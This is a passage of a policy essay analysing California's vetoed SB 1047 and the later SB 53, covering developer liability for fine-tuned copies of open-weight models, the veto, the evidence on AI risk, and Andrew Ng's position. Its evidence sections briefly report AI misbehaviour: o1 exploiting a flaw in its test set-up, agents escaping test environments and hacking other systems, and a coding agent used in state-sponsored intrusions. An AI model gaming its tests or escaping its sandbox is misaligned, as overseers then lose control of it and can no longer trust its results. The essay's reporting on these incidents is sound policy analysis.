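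The company would have been liable only if the Attorney General showed that the model materially enabled the attack and that an ordinary person could not reasonably have found the instructions elsewhere. Calvin says the developer would not have been responsible if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The Attorney General would also have had to prove a violation, such as failing to test what the model could do without its refusals. The company could then have owed a penalty of up to $20 million, plus damages for the attack.

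If the company had tested a stripped copy and found that it added little to what attackers could already do, it would have had a good defence. If the tests had shown that the copy could plan such an attack, refusals that anyone could remove for $2.50 would hardly have counted as an appropriate safeguard. A company offering the same model through its own servers could also have monitored requests and closed accounts, so the open developer had fewer ways to meet the same legal standard.

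The Assembly committee raised this problem in June. Its analysis cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. It also cited OpenAI's guidance that fine-tuning could begin to change a model's behaviour with about 200,000 tokens. Yet the bill held the original developer responsible for fine-tuning runs up to nearly a third the size of the original training. "It is not clear that this is possible," the analysis concluded. The committee's remedy was to let regulators adjust the threshold later.

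### The drafting problem over cheap fine-tunes

Section 22602(f)(3) of the enrolled bill, part of the definition of derivatives, was oddly drafted, and its literal meaning differed slightly from the usual reading. It excluded the stranger's $2.50 version because the fine-tuning cost less than $10 million, but it included a copy fine-tuned for $15 million with fewer than 3×10^25 operations. At 2024 prices, $10 million bought about 10^25 operations, so the item covered fine-tuning runs between about 10^25 and 3×10^25 operations. Once computing became three times cheaper, it would have covered no fine-tuned copies.

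The June version of the clause did not mention cost. Legislators probably added the $10 million figure to both definitions in August, when they should have defined a derivative as a copy fine-tuned for *less* than that. A court could have followed the evident purpose and treated the cheap copy as a derivative. It could also have found that the original covered model "materially enabled" the harm, whether or not the copy was a derivative, but a developer could have argued against liability based on the clause's literal wording.

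This is better evidence of ambiguity than anything Ng quoted, and it concerned the question that mattered most to open developers. It only partly helps his case, because the literal reading would have reduced their liability.

### Why the shutdown duty stopped at release

Some opponents thought the shutdown requirement alone would end open releases, since developers cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Fei-Fei Li called it a kill switch that would harm open-source AI. But the enrolled text required a developer to be able to stop training and to stop any covered models or derivatives it controlled, which did not include downloaded copies.

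The June wording was less clear. It covered only derivatives "controlled by a developer" but also listed "a covered model" without that limit. Brookings therefore hesitates to call Li's claim a misrepresentation, although unmodified copies counted as derivatives and Wiener had written in May that the duty ended once a developer released a model's weights. The August amendments applied the limit to covered models too. Mowshowitz thought this gave open developers a special exemption, which worried him because a model can still be dangerous when nobody can recall it.

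### Would Meta have stopped releasing its models?

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thought critics were right about the bill's effect on open models, even after Wiener had narrowed it. In late July 2024, before the final amendments, he argued in *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* (Understanding AI) that Meta's next large model might cross the threshold. Meta would then have to give reasonable assurance about derivatives, but it could not prevent someone from removing the model's safeguards, so keeping the weights private might be the only way to comply.

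Lee compared this to making truck manufacturers certify that nobody would fill a truck with fertiliser and diesel and use it as a bomb. He thought a future model might help defenders find weaknesses more than it helped attackers, but he wasn't sure whether a court would let Meta use that benefit to justify the risk. Corporate lawyers would advise against release when the law was unclear and the possible liability ran to millions of dollars.

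Mowshowitz, whom Lee quotes, answered that if the bill stopped companies from releasing a model, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped". He thought a company that can't release a model with reasonable care shouldn't release it. Lee accepted this for models that might threaten human survival, but not for models that pose more ordinary risks.

Mowshowitz is right that an open licence does not excuse releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. But he assumes that the law would stop only those models. Lee's lawyers would have to advise Meta before any court had ruled, so they would also stop some releases that a court would have allowed. Meta charged nothing for downloads, so even a small chance of a very large judgment might have outweighed the benefits of a release.

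The August amendments weakened Lee's argument but did not remove it. Meta would no longer have had to give assurance about what other people's copies of its models might do, and American negligence law usually weighs an activity's usefulness against its risks. But the bill's four factors didn't mention benefits, and Meta would still have had to take derivatives into account in its safeguards. Some chilling effect was likely for models near the frontier, though its size is unknown. Lee himself thought cheaper training might keep many capable models below $100 million and therefore outside the law.

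### Filtering the training data

Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a weak safeguard once its weights are public. A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which should be harder to reverse because an attacker has to teach the model that material instead of just removing its refusals.

A developer could have cited such filtering as evidence of reasonable care under SB 1047's four factors, especially if it had also tested what the model could do after someone fine-tuned it.

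The bill applied to any developer doing business in California, as Wiener told Y Combinator, so foreign developers doing business there would have had the same duties. But a judgment against a foreign company would not have retrieved the copies of its model people had already downloaded.

### Who lobbied for and against the bill

Ng warned in July that "vested interests wishing to stifle open-source" would lobby regulators to raise the cost of compliance. He had previously accused large companies of exaggerating AI's dangers to avoid competition from open models. The campaign over SB 1047 does not fit this account well. The bill's sponsors were advocacy groups, and OpenAI, which had the most to gain from restrictions on open competitors, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress also opposed it, according to the Assembly committee's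 analysis.

Anthropic is the best evidence for Ng's claim of an industry campaign against open source, since it sells access to proprietary models and eventually judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. But Anthropic lobbied mainly to make the bill less strict. Brookings says the company requested the limits on enforcement before harm occurs, and that these limits significantly reduced the bill's protective power. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also develops AI models, supported the bill, but one owner's support is not evidence of an industry campaign.

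Proprietary companies could still have benefited from a law they opposed. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, warned that SB 1047 would increase reliance on proprietary systems. Lee thought this could happen if training costs rose above $100 million but stayed low enough for Meta to keep giving models away. The best models would then be proprietary, and start-ups that needed open weights would have to use much weaker models.

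## The veto, the dispute over evidence, and the laws that followed

SB 1047 first passed the Senate in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By August the opposition had grown. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate accepted the amendments the next day by 30 to 9. Fortune (2024) gave the Assembly vote as 41 to 9, which leaves out seven ayes and seven noes that members added after the roll call, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). Six of those seven noes came from Democrats, Wiener's own party.

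Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. An override required two-thirds of both houses, which the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described as a major hurdle. The Senate had passed the bill with enough votes, but the Assembly vote was six short of the 54 needed.

### Newsom's reasons

The veto message comes closest to Ng's case on deployment. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He thought it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He also mentioned that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days, which is roughly the approach Ng recommended.

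Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported SB 1047, replied that it did not regulate functions. A business that used a released model to answer customers' questions had no duties under the bill. He expected rules on uses of AI to be much more burdensome. He quoted Dean Ball's warning about an existing rule under a Newsom order, which required companies seeking state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI.

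Newsom's next reason for the veto was that, by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be equally dangerous or worse. Taken at face value, this is an argument for covering more developers, including the small teams Ng wanted to protect. Ng could agree that computing power is a poor guide to danger. The obvious alternative is to regulate models by what they can do, but he had objected to that in June, when the bill still referred to "hazardous capability".

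Mowshowitz did not believe that this was Newsom's real reason. Newsom had warned of the bill's "chilling effect" only weeks earlier, and a lower threshold would hardly have made him more likely to sign. Mowshowitz thought that concern for the industry, lobbying or presidential ambitions explained the veto better. Ball was the only person he found who took at least some of the message as sincere. Newsom's motives are impossible to verify, but the size of the models can't have been a decisive objection, because a year later he signed SB 53, which also singles out models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts most of its duties on the largest companies.

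Newsom also complained that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He didn't explain the phrase, which presumably means a study of how abilities and risks change as models improve. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", because leading AI researchers had helped to craft it. This is a weak answer, because experts can base a bill on predictions as well as on measurements. Wiener had a stronger argument when he complained that the governor's office had not raised these points while there was still time to amend the bill.

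In the message, Newsom also agreed with Wiener on several points. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that "Safety protocols must be adopted". He asked for clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors, and thought that a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

### What Ng quoted and what he left out

Ng quoted the veto message twice in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*. His first quotation, the phrase about an empirical trajectory analysis, comes directly after the sentences in the message that call for safety protocols and proactive guardrails. Ng omitted those sentences and the warning about smaller models. His readers would have learned that the governor wanted evidence-based regulation, but not that he wanted mandatory safeguards against catastrophe.

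The second quotation is odder, because in it Newsom was praising an institute that worked on some of the risks Ng considered speculative. Ng wrote that the federal government's work, unlike the bill, was "informed by evidence-based approaches". Newsom's message used those words to describe the US AI Safety Institute's guidance on national security risks. The institute was a federal body that tested advanced models. In the same letter, Ng cited Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and complained that "AI safety" had come to mean a set of speculative risks with little basis in science.

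### How much evidence there was in 2024

Ng wanted regulation "based on science, not science-fiction", and he blamed bills like SB 1047 on stories about dangerous superintelligence. But none of the bill's four kinds of critical harm required superintelligence. Two mainly concerned people using AI to make weapons or attack infrastructure. Even the third, harm from a model acting with limited human oversight, could come from a fairly ordinary agent with too much access. Ng's criticism is better read as a claim that nobody had shown models could contribute to such harms.

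For biological weapons, this was largely true. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) compared attack plans made by teams with and without a language model, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI gave 50 biology experts and 50 students research tasks related to making a biological threat. Those with GPT-4 and the internet did slightly better than those with the internet alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Then on 12 September, 17 days before the veto, OpenAI rated its new o1 model a "medium" risk in this area because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat.

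The evidence on hacking was stronger. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang et al., 2024) tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 publicly known software flaws. The agent exploited 87 percent of them when it had their published descriptions and 7 percent when it did not, so it could exploit flaws described to it but rarely find them itself. OpenAI's tests of o1 also produced a small example of unplanned behaviour. When the target of a hacking exercise failed to start, the model exploited a mistake in the test set-up to get the answer.

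Supporters also relied heavily on expert opinion. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its June analysis with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of risks up to human extinction. Senator Scott Wiener's office cited a survey in which 73 percent of AI researchers expressed "substantial" or "extreme" concern that AI would fall into the hands of dangerous groups. Such opinions are a reason to investigate these risks, but they don't measure what any model can do.

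Ng was therefore right that the catastrophic risks were unproven, but the bill did not treat them as proven, since it required developers to test for them. In his letter, Ng called for more research into AI risks and more transparency about models, including through red teaming. He and Wiener disagreed about whether the law should force companies to look for evidence of catastrophic risks, and whether it should stop a release if they found some.

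### What 2025 and 2026 added

In June 2025 the expert group that Newsom had convened after the veto published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The report found that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown since the March draft. Fei-Fei Li, one of the allies Ng thanked for defeating SB 1047, helped lead the group. A month earlier Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

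The best experiment so far supports Ng. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from AI models, and both groups could use the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the others completed the core set of tasks, not a significant difference. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the hard part of making a biological weapon is the practical work. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect, and the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The trial is also weak evidence about how much a trained biologist would gain, or about the models of late 2026.

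By contrast, evidence that AI can aid cyberattacks has grown. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them, with the AI doing most of the work. In October 2026 the programming language PHP, which an estimated 70 percent of websites use, needed emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web (2026) reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* that security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and some organisations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily limited access to their sites.

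Both sides can cite the PHP case as evidence. Defenders found and fixed the flaws, as Ng had predicted, and by 26 October nobody had reported mass exploitation, although attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers. But an attacker with the same models could have found the flaws first, and exploiting a flaw in so many websites could plausibly cause $500 million of damage. In 2024 the published experiments mostly involved flaws that people already knew about.

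Anthropic and OpenAI have also disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the European Commission was planning formal investigations of both companies. The incidents were not critical harms as SB 1047 defined them, but they show that a model can attack outside systems during testing, without anyone intending it and before any customer has built an application. That makes it hard to call the bill's third category science fiction.

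### SB 53

Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025 and expanded it that July. According to Project Liberty (2025), it reflected many of the expert group's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

| | SB 1047 (enrolled text) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
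| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained | Not prohibited |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care, with damages and penalties tied to computing costs | No such duty; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None required |
| Disclosure | Redacted safety protocol and audit report | Safety framework, and a report on each new model |
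| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

SB 53 addresses "catastrophic risk", which The New Republic summarises as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion of damage. A company has to publish a framework for dealing with such risks and can be fined for not following it, but the state does not judge whether the framework is good enough. The law also does not hold the company responsible for a copy of its model that a stranger has fine-tuned.

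This removes most of what Ng objected to in practice, but it doesn't satisfy his principle, because the duties still fall on developers of a general-purpose technology. Others thought Wiener had given up too much. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group for AI regulation, points out that a company could announce that it does essentially nothing about these risks, or drop a commitment just by publishing a new policy. Without outside verification, the group expected enforcement only in fairly egregious cases. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set out a framework for independent audits of AI systems.

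### New York and Washington

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), though like SB 53 it avoided SB 1047's rules on developer liability. Andreessen Horowitz and other technology groups fought the bill. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that one industry campaign group had spent at least $300,000 opposing AI regulation in the state that year. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to SB 53. It takes effect in 2027 (Fox News, 2026).

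A 2025 budget bill in Congress included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation until the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, but only Congress or a court can set aside a state's statute. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, there was still no comprehensive federal AI law in late October 2026, and the main test of the White House's position was a court fight over Colorado's AI law.

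States are still defending their power to regulate AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in November, in *‘Humans must stay in control’*, that the National Governors Association wants federal rules for national risks, with states free to protect consumers, workers and children. If Congress divided responsibility this way, catastrophic risk would probably become a federal matter, and laws such as SB 53 would be the most vulnerable to preemption. In early December, a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate were still arguing over federal preemption at an event covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

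### Ng's views since the veto

Ng was disappointed that the moratorium failed. In *How The U.S. “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shape AI Regulation* (2025), a July letter in The Batch, he argued that lobbyists are most likely to get bad laws passed while a technology is new, because companies can then exaggerate its dangers unchecked. Some companies, he said, use the fear to burden their competitors. He expected regulators to recognize the exaggeration eventually, and a pause would give them time. He thought ten years might have been too long and suggested about two, covering only the most problematic proposals.

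Ng's view of SB 1047 had not changed. He compared the bill to holding the maker of a hammer liable for what someone does with it, the same argument he had made using electric motors. He expected the RAISE Act, in the form the legislature had just passed, to hamper open source "without making anyone meaningfully safer". He preferred the final version of a Texas law, which legislators had narrowed to specific application areas and which put more of the burden on government agencies than on companies.

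The moratorium is in tension with Ng's support for regulating applications. In the same letter, he praised bans on non-consensual deepfake pornography and misleading marketing, and states have passed many laws of this kind. A broad moratorium would have threatened some of them along with the laws he disliked, which may be why he proposed a narrower one. He also disagreed with Newsom about state regulation, since Newsom had used the message Ng celebrated to defend California's right to act alone.

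In June 2026 Ng made a partial concession on cybersecurity in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, but he began the letter by complaining of years of lobbying "for regulatory capture or to suppress open source". Soon afterwards he criticised the US government and Anthropic for restricting what others could do with frontier models. In August, according to The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026), he told an interviewer that a few large laboratories were still spreading fear to get regulation that suited them. He now takes cybersecurity risks more seriously, but he hasn't changed his view of who benefits from regulation, and he still opposes making developers liable for misuse.

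### Who has released open models

Meta released the open-weight Llama 4 models in April 2025, and OpenAI followed with two open models that August. The largest releases have increasingly come from China, where DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have published the weights of leading models. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* noted in July 2026 that no American company had an open equivalent of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot published the weights of a successor, K3.1 Pro, in November. The 17 April issue of The Batch (2026) had already reported in a headline that Meta, whose next release had been at the centre of the argument over SB 1047, was pivoting away from open weights.

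People are still arguing about open-weight models, as they did in 2024. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, described a 2026 open letter in favour of such models. Its signatories argued that openness lets a broad community find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. Anthropic did not sign the letter and published its own response. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #179 Part 2* that open-weight frontier models are unsafe and that nothing can fix this.

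These releases don't show whether Ng's prediction about SB 1047 was right. Many of the models would have fallen outside the bill. DeepSeek, for example, put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million, far below the bill's $100 million threshold. The effects of SB 53 can't settle the question either, because that law does not hold developers responsible for modified copies of their models. And Meta changed course without SB 1047 in effect, a decision that would have looked like proof that Ng was right if Newsom had signed the bill.
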